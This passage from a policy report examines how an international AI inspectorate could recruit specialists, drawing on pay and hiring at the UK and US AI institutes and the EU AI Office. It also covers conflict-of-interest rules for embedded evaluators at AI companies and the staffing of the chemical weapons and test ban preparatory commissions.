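| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–53,380 | £105,000–115,000 | 70–87% |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–60,395 | £125,000–135,000 | 68–81% |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | 94% |

Only senior leaders at the institute earn more than £145,000 (about $195,000). That ceiling is well below the lowest salary Anthropic typically advertised for researchers in 2025, and staff receive no shares. After income tax and national insurance, £145,000 leaves about £89,000 ($119,000), less than the $130,000 that a new P-4 on the UN scale takes home in The Hague. The institute has still filled more than 100 technical posts, so the UN scale alone would not stop an inspectorate from hiring capable engineers, though it might stop one from hiring the few people who have run the largest training projects.

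The allowance lets the institute pay more for a scarce skill without moving the specialist to a more senior civil service grade. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so a raise from one to the other comes from the allowance. At an inspectorate, an allowance of 94% of net base salary would add about $81,000 a year to a new P-4's pay. That would close nearly all of the salary gap with the San Francisco researcher, but less than a third of the gap when shares are included. The UN's own recruitment incentive is capped at 25%.

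British staff lose some of the benefit in their pensions, because the employer contributes only on base salary. The contribution rate is unusually high, at 28.97%, but at level 7 the contribution is about £21,600, or 15% of total pay.

### Hiring outside the normal rules

British civil service posts normally go to the winner of an open competition. In 2024 the institute told the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, that its candidates were used to starting a job within a week of applying. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes its solution, called class approvals. The commission agreed in advance that the institute could fill a small number of posts of a specified type without open competition, provided that candidates passed technical and behavioural interviews. It monitored the results, later raised the number of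 posts and has since offered the arrangement to other organisations.

The law allows these exceptions for urgent needs and for specialist skills that the government wants for a fixed period. The commission publishes only the exceptions it approves for senior grades, so outsiders cannot easily check how the institute fills its ordinary engineering posts. The commission, which helped to design the scheme, also gives no figures for how much time the scheme saved.

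The AI Security Institute probably takes much longer than a week to hire technical staff. Its job listing for a post in the cyber team, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, lists a written application, a screening interview, a take-home test and three more interviews. The successful candidate must then pass security vetting. A slow process loses candidates who have other offers, but a work test guards against a poor appointment better than an impressive employer on a CV does.

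The AI Security Institute can recruit technical staff from almost any country and sponsors their visas. Other staff have to meet the civil service's nationality rules, according to the institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Vetting can be a bigger obstacle than nationality. Both of the 2026 vacancies require a clearance that normally calls for five years' residence in Britain, though the institute's careers page gives the usual minimum as two. Someone newly arrived from abroad would meet neither requirement. But not every post requires vetting, and an American, Xander Davies, leads the team that tries to break through models' safeguards.

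The institute also takes people on secondment, sometimes with different benefits. Several of its leaders came from AI companies, including Jade Leung, who led a governance team at OpenAI before becoming the institute's chief technology officer. The top posts have changed hands often for such a young organisation. Adam Beaumont took over as interim director in September 2025 and was still interim the following May. The institute's careers page now describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist, though the institute still listed him in that post in June 2026. Leung became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). None of these changes is evidence that a company hired someone away.

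### The American centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present role under President Trump in June 2025. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which would put CAISI at a few dozen people. In 2026 CAISI had about $15 million to spend, including $5 million from a $10 million loan spread over two years. The British institute had almost six times as much.

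The two institutes have almost the same pay ceiling, so pay is not the main difference between them. A research scientist post that CAISI advertised in December 2025, in NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, offered $120,579 to $195,200. The top figure was the legal cap on most federal salaries that year. NIST has long had its own pay bands, which give managers more room than the general federal scale, but they cannot go above the cap.

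CAISI's hiring rules are less flexible. A CAISI vacancy, formally titled IT specialist, was open for 25 days over Christmas. NIST read only the first two pages of each CV, and applicants had to state the hours they had worked in each earlier job for that experience to count.

Employees must also be US citizens, which excludes much of the field. MacroPolo's figures for 2022 imply that at least 57% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degree abroad, though some have since become citizens. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also mentions guest researcher arrangements, which may let the centre work with some non-citizens.

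CAISI has offices in San Francisco and Washington, so recruits from San Francisco AI companies need not move. Staff at both offices work in person. On 30 September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses a newer name for the centre, listed six teams, none of which was hiring.

### Political change and retention

The American centre has had four changes of leadership since Trump returned to office in January 2025. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left that February and later joined Anthropic. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director, and the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. A Commerce Department official told the Daily Signal only that the department had decided to move in a different direction (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*,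 2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, a former head of the energy department's science office, resigned after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed details of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Researchers who had joined partly to publish lost one of the main benefits that had made up for lower pay. CAISI's tests also seem to have had little influence that summer on the government's decisions to restrict new models from Anthropic and delay one from OpenAI.

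CyberScoop reports that NIST has lost more than 700 positions since January 2025. Its information technology laboratory lost about 89 people in a year, nearly a quarter of its staff, and has 289 left. These losses are a poor guide to CAISI's, because the centre reports directly to NIST's director. Lawfare described reduced capacity at the AI institute as unsurprising, since the Biden administration had created it to serve a particular approach to AI risk.

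Some of the centre's best-known staff stayed anyway. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions, joined in 2024 and was still head of AI safety in mid-2026. He had stayed through a change of president, a change of the centre's name and the removal of a director. His case shows that political trouble does not drive out everyone who could earn more elsewhere, though he may be unusually committed.

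Britain's experience suggests that a change of government need not disrupt an institute. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the AI Security Institute, and the Labour government elected in July 2024 kept it and let it grow. By May 2026 the institute had £360 million in government funding. Congress could give CAISI some of the same stability by writing its role into law, as a bill before the House science committee proposed in June 2026, though the bill would have raised CAISI's annual funding only to $20 million.

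### The European Commission's AI Office

Unlike both institutes, the AI Office can enforce the law. The European Commission set it up in 2024 to apply the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate these models, and to demand information from their developers and fine them.

In May 2024 the Commission planned for more than 140 staff, and in 2025 it counted more than 125. Those totals cover five units and include lawyers, economists, policy officials and assistants as well as engineers. One unit dealt with AI safety and another with regulation and compliance, while the other three had jobs such as supporting research and encouraging companies to use AI. If staff were spread evenly, about 50 people would have worked in the safety and compliance units, and only some of them could have tested a model.

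The Commission hired its first technology specialists as contract agents, temporary staff who can normally work there for no more than six years. Basic pay started at roughly €4,000 a month, plus 16% for most people who moved to Belgium from abroad. Candidates had to be EU citizens. Applications closed in March 2024 and the preferred start was that autumn, so a successful applicant could wait about six months. The low pay, long wait and nationality rule made these jobs less attractive than those Britain offered technical staff.

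A team of that size could probably have built a case against one or two companies, since an investigation relies on documents and lawyers as well as tests. It could hardly have evaluated every major new model itself, given that the British institute needed more than 100 technical staff to test about 30 models in under three years. The Commission seems to have expected this, and it planned to enforce the law partly with people it did not employ. In 2025 it sought contractors for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety, and it provided for a panel of up to 60 independent scientists who can alert the office to dangerous models. The 2025 headcount does not show how well staffed the office was when its powers began a year later.

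Singapore and China relied more on existing institutions. Singapore designated a research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its institute, and China's counterpart is a network of universities and research bodies. This approach saves a government from negotiating new civil service pay scales, but it leaves researchers dependent on their home institutions for their next job, much like secondees.

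### Why specialists accept the job

The British institute offers technical recruits early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, chances to publish and freedom from pressure to build products. It also advertises influence on government. These offers reflect what its experienced recruiters believe attracts people, but the advertisements do not show which offers persuaded anyone.

Staff give similar reasons. On the institute's careers page, Irving describes working alongside technical, policy and civil service experts as "extremely motivating", and Yarin Gal, a former research director, stresses the chance to have an impact. Employers choose such statements to attract applicants, so they are weak evidence. The New York Times reports that many staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars and that some call their time there a "tour of duty". Davies joined the institute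 from Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

People's sacrifices are better evidence of their motives than their statements. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic when he joined in 2023. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of that year and perhaps $900 billion by May 2026. He could not have known how much the sale would cost him, and an investor's finances differ from an engineer's, but few people would make that sacrifice to improve a CV. Motives are harder to separate for younger staff, who may accept low pay both to serve the public and because two years of testing unreleased models may raise their later salaries.

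Early access to new models is probably the most distinctive thing the institute offers technical staff. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos, an Anthropic model then too dangerous to release, and it published its findings within six days of the model's announcement. But companies provide this access voluntarily, and in September the White House asked them to hold back new models from the institute until American agencies finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that access resumed after 17 days. The pause was probably too short to make anyone resign, but a permanent loss would test how much access matters to staff.

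Other attractions are also limited, because the institute keeps much of its research private and companies do not tell its researchers how they trained their leading models. Even so, Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with drawing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay. Surveying departing staff and recording how many candidates refused offers, and why, would make it clearer which benefits matter.

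Short commitments make recruitment easier but raise turnover. Turnover would hurt an inspectorate more than a research institute because an inspectorate's specialists must also learn how to inspect.

### Chip designers and data-centre engineers

CAISI's six teams cover agent security, cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, general assessments of models, tests in everyday use, and partnerships. None specialises in chips or data centres. The British security engineer's job includes checking hardware and software suppliers, but mainly to protect the institute's own systems. These bodies' success in hiring machine-learning researchers is therefore weak evidence of whether a government could hire hardware specialists for inspections.

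Pay varies widely among hardware specialists. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay in May 2024 at about $155,000 for computer hardware engineers and $112,000 for electrical engineers, before tax. A P-3 recruit in The Hague starts on $108,000 after tax. An inspectorate could therefore probably use the ordinary UN scale to hire people who understand a data centre's power supply, cooling and wiring, though the current building boom may have pushed their pay up. Designers of leading AI chips would be harder to hire on that scale, given how much Nvidia pays its staff.

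Early access to models would not attract many of these people. A chip designer might instead value examining several manufacturers' products in detail, which no manufacturer can offer. A data-centre engineer might like to see how rival companies solve the same problems. But design work moves quickly, and a few years away from it could hurt a career.

Specialists in tamper resistance, who find ways to open or alter a device without leaving a trace, often build their reputations by publishing attacks. An inspectorate could not let them publish a flaw in a seal it still used, but it could promise to let them publish once it had replaced the seal, just as software researchers often publish a flaw after the company has fixed it. Governments could also pay for more research in this field before a treaty exists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the British institute could work on AI verification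 with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, which would give more engineers a reason to enter the field.

### What an international body could copy

An inspectorate could adopt the British allowance if its member states agreed. It could also adapt class approvals. Member states might let the head of the secretariat fill up to 25 specialist posts without the usual long advertising period, provided that every candidate passed a practical test and the secretariat published each appointee's nationality. Fast hiring tends to favour people existing staff already know, which would work against geographical balance, so governments would probably want a firm cap.

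Requirements for years of experience would be the easiest to change. People can apply for the British security vacancy without meeting every criterion, and engineering ability counts for more than a long CV. The OPCW's thresholds would probably have excluded Davies at 25. An inspectorate could keep such thresholds for team leaders and drop them for model testers.

The inspectorate could also open an office near the AI companies, as CAISI has done. The IAEA has regional safeguards offices in Toronto and Tokyo. An office in San Francisco would spare some American recruits a move to Europe, and one in an Asian city would help avoid the impression that the inspectorate was an American body. The inspectorate should have less trouble with visas than a national institute, since host governments normally agree to admit an international organisation's staff whatever their nationality.

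Security vetting would be much harder to copy. An international secretariat can check references and past employers, but only governments can search intelligence files. If the host country vetted every recruit, it could quietly block people from countries it distrusted. Each government could instead vet the inspectors proposed for its territory, but this would give it another reason to refuse them.

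A treaty could make early access to models a legal right rather than a favour, and extend it to training records. This would attract some specialists more than anything a national institute now offers, even if they had less freedom to publish.

International contracts would protect staff from the effects of an election in any one country, but not from political pressure by member states. In April 2002, at the urging of the United States, OPCW member states voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss the organization's first Director-General, José Bustani, partway through his second term. The International Labour Organization's tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but by then the OPCW had replaced him.

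## Inspectors who come from AI companies and go back to them

An AI inspectorate would have to hire many of its specialists from the companies it inspects, and most of them would probably return to the industry afterwards. The companies could influence the inspectors even if governments did not try to.

### Shares, jobs and familiarity

An inspector who owns shares in an inspected company loses money if a finding lowers the share price. Someone who joins with $1 million of shares would lose $50,000 if a finding cut the price by 5%, which is more than four months' take-home pay for a new P-4 in The Hague. Shares in a rival company are just as much of a problem, because a harsh finding could raise their value.

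The remedy is to sell the shares. Inspectors who cannot sell at once, as may happen with a private company's shares, should recuse themselves from any decision about that company until the sale. The inspectorate would also have to forbid arrangements that let an employee's shares keep vesting while the employee is away. American officials who must sell can postpone the capital gains tax if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds. International staff would need their home governments to offer something similar.

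An inspector's hope of a future job at an AI company is harder to deal with than a financial stake, because the inspector can't sell it. This hope can influence inspectors even if no company has made them an offer, since they know which companies pay well. An inspectorate can require inspectors to recuse themselves as soon as job talks begin. It can also bar former inspectors from working for a given company during a cooling-off period.

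Familiarity can bias an inspector even when no money is involved. An inspector who spends years among a company's engineers may come to share their assumptions and accept explanations that an outsider would question. A former employee may start out that way. A posting limit addresses this by capping the years an inspector may cover one company, without ending their employment at the inspectorate. Pairing inspectors also helps, particularly if only one comes from industry. If each stays for three years and the inspectorate replaces one of them every 18 months, every newcomer joins a colleague who has been there for 18 months.

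A tenure limit also keeps inspectors from becoming too familiar with a company, but it gives them more reason to hope for a job at one, because they must all find new work when their term ends. If nobody resigns and recruitment is steady, the share of staff in their last two years is 67% under a single three-year term, 29% under a seven-year limit and 10% under a twenty-year limit. A posting limit moves inspectors to another company but lets them keep their jobs.

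Evidence from factory audits also favours posting limits over tenure limits. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers to large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had audited the same factory before, and when the team had less experience or training. An inspectorate would therefore want experienced people who are new to the site. Some factories may have fixed their problems by the second visit, so leniency may not explain all of the difference.

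### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at operating nuclear power plants, normally at least two at each site. They work at the plant every day and live nearby. The NRC limits each inspector to seven years at one plant, up from five. An inspector who reaches the limit can move to another plant or to an office job, so the NRC loses only that person's daily contact with one site. Its ethics rules also bar inspectors, their spouses and their young children from owning shares in many of the companies it regulates.

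Many inspectors leave a plant well before the seventh year because they are promoted or ask for a transfer. The NRC has had difficulty filling resident posts, partly because a new posting usually means moving house, often to a rural area where a spouse may struggle to find work. A shorter limit would make this worse by requiring more moves. With 100 posts and everyone staying to the limit, about 14 inspectors would move each year under a seven-year limit and 20 under a five-year one. AI companies are mostly in or near large cities, and several have offices close to one another, so an AI inspectorate could rotate its staff more often with less disruption to their families.

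Inspectors who live near a plant can still miss a serious fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had built up over several years while resident inspectors worked at the site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own review found that it had left gaps in its staffing of the plant and failed to follow up warning signs. Leaving an inspector's post empty may do more harm than letting an inspector stay too long.

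### Bank examiners

American bank supervisors use rotation too, but Congress has also restricted where examiners can work next. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest banks and normally changes the examiner in charge after five years. In 2004 a Senate investigation criticised the agency's former lead examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington, who had gone on to work for the bank. Riggs had helped the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet hide money.

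In 2004, Congress banned some bank examiners from going to work for banks they had recently overseen. The ban took effect in December 2005 and covers examiners who had lead responsibility for a bank for at least two of their last twelve months in the job. For a year after leaving, they may not take pay from that bank or its parent company as an employee, director or consultant. An examiner who breaks the ban can be fined up to $250,000, excluded from the banking industry for up to five years, or both.

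The ban is narrow. Junior team members can join the bank at once, and a lead examiner can immediately join one of its competitors. If an examiner is rotated to a different bank and resigns eleven months later, the ban no longer covers the first bank, even though the examiner may have been hoping for a job there all along. Counting a longer period of past work would prevent this. The UN counts three years for its purchasing staff, who must wait a year after leaving before they work for any supplier they dealt with in that period.

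Research is mixed on whether the prospect of a private-sector job makes officials lenient. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more regulators left for private employers when enforcement was stricter. This does not fit a simple trade of leniency for jobs, and banks may instead want people who understand difficult rules. But in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

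The patent evidence seems more relevant to an AI inspectorate than the banking study, because the researchers could compare how the same examiner treated a future employer and other firms. The banking study measured staff flows across the whole industry, which could hide favours by a few people. However, a patent examiner decides thousands of routine cases largely alone, whereas members of an inspection team can check each other's judgement.

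### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two AI companies began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, have company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms for those two evaluators. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the plans for METR and for Goodfire, a company that analyses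 the inner workings of models.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's risk staff have | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls within them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
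| METR at OpenAI | Saved copies and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Independent, subject to OpenAI's rules on redaction and delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

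OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access like an employee's, but Mowshowitz argues that the pilot does not provide it. Transluce agrees that its own part of the pilot does not, and it must ask OpenAI for any further access. Several safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

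OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Apollo's staff may talk to OpenAI employees but can't publish what they learn that way unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

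METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that evidence is missing but cannot check it.

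Bank examiners also publish little about individual banks, but they report to an agency that can order a bank to change. METR has no such power, so it depends more on what it can publish. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's access also depends on Anthropic's consent. An AI inspectorate with a treaty right of entry would be more like the bank examiners, because it could give governments the full evidence even if the public saw only a summary.

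### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It is funded by donations, though it refuses any from employees of leading AI companies, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. But it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it evaluates. Transluce is taking no payment for its six weeks at OpenAI, though OpenAI is covering computing costs and equipment.

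Apollo Research generally charges the organisations it evaluates a market rate. It refuses payment that depends on the result and recuses any employee with a financial interest in the company. Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The company aims to publish a proposal on government support by 15 December.

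An experiment in Gujarat, India, supports pooled funding. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, compared the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their pollution auditors, with one that assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much the source of payment mattered by itself.

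### What evaluators disclose about jobs and friendships

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. This covers an individual's shares but not investments in the evaluator itself. Anthropic bought a stake in Goodfire in 2025, as Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. If Anthropic still holds the stake, OpenAI's main competitor partly owns Goodfire, one of OpenAI's evaluators. According to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

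OpenAI's protocol for the pilot covers disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Transluce's published terms let OpenAI approve Transluce's staff and screen them for conflicts, but contain no rule on rotation or on working for OpenAI later. A company has good reason to exclude an evaluator who might join a rival but less reason to exclude one who hopes to join the company itself, so the evaluator's employer or a third party should check for that second conflict.

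Transluce will also report its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. Bak-Coleman objects that the standard's employment question covers only people who work for the AI company or a competitor at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left the company last month or has an offer from it can truthfully answer no. By his account, one evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the AEF-1 checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. He also found that a METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on a report that covered OpenAI.

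Other professions have stricter rules. Bak-Coleman notes that the journal *PNAS* requires authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. American heart associations let experts with relevant company ties discuss a medical guideline but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. US government officials must stop working on matters that affect a company once they start discussing a job with it. An AI inspectorate could combine these rules by letting a former employee explain how a company's systems work but not sign the finding. If it barred people from inspecting a former employer for 48 months, an inspector on a three-year contract who came straight from a company could not inspect it before the contract ended.

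Barring specialists from inspecting their recent employers would leave an inspectorate short of expertise if many of them came from one company. If eight of its 25 specialists had recently worked for the largest developer, only 17 could inspect that developer, and those 17 would know its systems least well. The inspectorate could still use much of the other eight's knowledge by letting them advise.

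Familiarity is the hardest conflict of interest to capture in a disclosure checklist. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to recuse itself. Those rules suit a profession with many thousands of members, but AI safety research is a small field concentrated around San Francisco, and excluding everyone with friends at a leading company would leave few qualified evaluators. It is more practical to pair evaluators who have such friends with people from other countries or professions.

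### What a cooling-off year costs

The next table shows what the San Francisco researcher in the earlier example would lose, before adjusting for prices, if a ban added a year out of industry. It assumes that the old job would still pay $215,000 in salary and $200,000 in shares after tax, and that the researcher does no other work.

| Total loss, after tax | Salary only | Salary and shares |
|---|---|---|
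| Three years at P-4, no ban | $247,000 | $847,000 |
| With an unpaid year out | $462,000 | $1,262,000 |
| With a year's leave on P-4 pay | $327,000 | $1,127,000 |
| With a year's leave on industry salary | $247,000 | $1,047,000 |

An unpaid ban would nearly double the salary a candidate loses, so it would probably deter many candidates. A university or government job during the year would reduce the loss. But a year away from the newest models could also damage a researcher's later career, and leave pay would not make up for that.

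Paid leave is affordable. If 25 specialists each stayed three years, about eight would leave each year, and paying those eight at the P-4 rate for a year would cost roughly $1.1 million. Paying their industry salaries instead would cost about $1.8 million. The cost falls if people stay longer, because fewer leave each year. The inspectorate could also enforce the ban by stopping payments to anyone who broke it.

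A ban on AI companies hiring recent inspectors would be easier to enforce against the companies than against the inspectors. Enforcing it against inspectors would be difficult because an international organisation, unlike a bank regulator, cannot fine a former employee, and California, where many AI companies are based, refuses to enforce most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. Governments that join an AI agreement could instead impose the ban on companies in their territory, and the inspectorate could publish departures so that others could check compliance.

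The ban could cover only companies that a person had inspected in the past year. A specialist who had inspected two of ten large developers in that time could then join any of the other eight immediately. Frequent rotation would leave fewer companies open, because each new posting adds one to the banned list. A posting limit of two or three years would normally keep the list to one or two companies, while still preventing an inspector from spending a whole career with the same engineers.

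Even a strict ban would not stop inspectors from hoping for a job. A company could wait a year to reward a friendly inspector, and a large reward would still be worth having. The ban mainly prevents the most obvious exchanges of favors for jobs and makes secret job talks during an inspection less useful. A narrow ban with paid leave and immediate recusal when job talks begin would probably protect the inspectorate nearly as well as an industry-wide ban, and it would deter far fewer recruits.

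### Commercial secrets

Former inspectors also take knowledge with them. An AI specialist might remember how a company mixed its training data or which expensive methods failed. Knowledge of failed methods is especially hard to police, because a new employer could benefit from it without copying anything, for example if the former inspector advised against an experiment.

OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards. In a serious case, the Director-General can waive a person's legal immunity so that a national court can hear the case. Under the Convention, the organisation is not liable if a staff member breaks confidentiality, so a company that lost a secret would have to pursue the individual. An AI developer might reasonably want more protection, such as a compensation fund, given how much its secrets are worth. Five years would probably cover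 most training methods, since they go out of date quickly, but knowledge of a security weakness could stay dangerous for longer.

A duty of secrecy does not always restrain someone who has joined the industry. In 2014 a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York went to work for Goldman Sachs and obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague. He also did work involving a bank he had supervised, although the New York Fed had temporarily barred him from doing so. Goldman dismissed him and later paid $50 million to New York's regulator and about $36 million to the Federal Reserve. Penalties of that size give companies a reason to supervise the former inspectors they hire.

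An inspectorate can also limit how much each person learns. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. An AI inspectorate could do the same and let inspectors examine the most sensitive training records only on the company's own machines. These limits would reduce what a departing inspector could reveal, but colleagues who had not seen the evidence would be less able to notice if that inspector had been too lenient.

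## Staffing an interim AI body before its treaty is in force

Governments that sign an AI agreement may take years to ratify it. If inspections are to begin when the agreement takes effect, an interim body has to hire and train the inspectors before then. Two preparatory commissions have tried this. The chemical weapons commission worked for about four years and then handed over to the OPCW. The nuclear test ban commission is still operating after thirty years because its treaty has not entered into force.

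### Hiring without a start date

People who join an interim body do not know when or whether the inspections they are preparing for will begin. The Chemical Weapons Convention was to take effect 180 days after the 65th state ratified it. According to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Final Report* (1997), the commission planned to expand its staff at the 65th ratification, in July 1994 at the earliest. That ratification came on 31 October 1996.

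A job in the interim body does not guarantee one in the permanent organisation either. When the chemical weapons commission closed, the transfer agreement protected the accrued benefits of the staff whom the OPCW's new Director-General chose to recruit. Staff could also lose their jobs because of their nationality. The commission, which had 162 member states, hired citizens of any state that had signed the Convention. The OPCW may employ only citizens of states that have joined, and it could have opened with as few as 65 members. An able recruit might therefore have had to leave because their country's parliament had not yet approved the Convention. An interim AI body would have the same problem on a larger scale if the United States signed an agreement and the Senate did not approve it.

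The chemical weapons commission charged its members compulsory dues, but many paid late. Two weeks before the Convention took effect, 97 members still owed 11.3 million guilders for the final expansion, out of a budget of 30.4 million, just when the commission needed to hire. Gifts did little to fill the gap, and the only one listed for training was £60,000 from Britain.

Inspectors also have few chances to practise, because no government has to admit them until the treaty is in force. They can rehearse or visit sites by invitation, but a host who has volunteered is unlikely to obstruct them.

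An AI specialist who gave up unvested shares to join the interim body would be taking a large risk. The body could share that risk by promising six months' pay to anyone who lost their post because the treaty failed or the permanent body did not hire them. For 50 specialists at grade P-4 in The Hague, this would cost at most about $3.3 million.

### The first chemical weapons inspectors

While it waited for ratifications, the chemical weapons commission had 123 posts, 66 of them professional. The 65th ratification allowed the commission to fill another 106. By 11 April 1997, 18 days before the Convention took effect, it had filled 175 of the 229. About half the new posts were still empty more than five months after they became available, although governments had agreed to the two-stage plan years earlier.

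Recruiting inspectors went faster because the commission had prepared for it. An OPCW index of the commission's papers shows that government experts had already approved a letter of appointment and a secrecy agreement for trainees. In January 1997, about ten weeks after the ratification, 148 people began the training course.

OPCW's *Training of Group C Inspectors* (2004) describes a 20-week training programme, much of it spread over 14 countries, including China, France, India, Russia and Britain. Only a few trainees knew anything about chemical weapons or how to make them, so the secretariat relied heavily on states that had weapons or programmes to protect against them. Some of the hosts, such as Russia and India, had stockpiles that the new inspectors would later check. Using many countries limited how much any one of them could teach badly or leave out.

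The course ended three weeks after the Convention took effect. The OPCW recruited 85% of the trainees, 122 as inspectors and four as inspection assistants (OPCW 1998). The recruits came from 48 countries, with 13 from India, seven from Russia and five from the United States. By January 1998 the organisation had carried out 134 inspections in 22 countries. A second group of about 80, chosen from as many as 1,500 applicants, then began a similar course as the OPCW worked towards a planned total of 211 inspectors.

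The OPCW trained people before hiring them, which gave it five months to watch them at work. The trainees risked ending up without a job there, as 22 of the first 148 did. AI engineers with other offers would probably refuse such terms unless an employer at home kept a post open for them.

By 2004 the OPCW could do most of the training itself. It gave 20 new inspectors three-year contracts at the start and trained them in seven weeks, mostly at headquarters. The course was shorter mainly because the OPCW lacked money, and it was workable only because each newcomer could then join a team with experienced colleagues, which nobody could do in 1997. Even this course took 570 working days to prepare, or about 28 per new inspector.

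An interim AI body would probably need something closer to the 20-week version. National AI institutes could teach model testing, and government laboratories could teach work on large computers. Few countries besides the United States and China could offer practice at a site where companies train the largest models, so the hosts would be less varied than in 1997.

### Inspectors on call

The test ban commission trains experts who stay in their ordinary jobs and would join an inspection at short notice. It calls them surrogate inspectors because the treaty's official list of inspectors does not yet exist. CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Training* puts their number at about 170. Governments nominate them, except for some who work in the secretariat. They stay on the roster as long as their government maintains the nomination and they refresh their skills and remain physically fit.

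The commission has built up this roster slowly. Its first two rounds of training produced just over 100 people, according to CTBTO's *Training the third generation of on-site inspectors*, and the third had 50 places. CTBTO (2016) invited governments to nominate candidates for the third round and said it would choose partly by geography and gender. It expected the courses to take about three and a half years, but the round finished in 2021, about five years after it began. The pandemic probably caused some of the delay.

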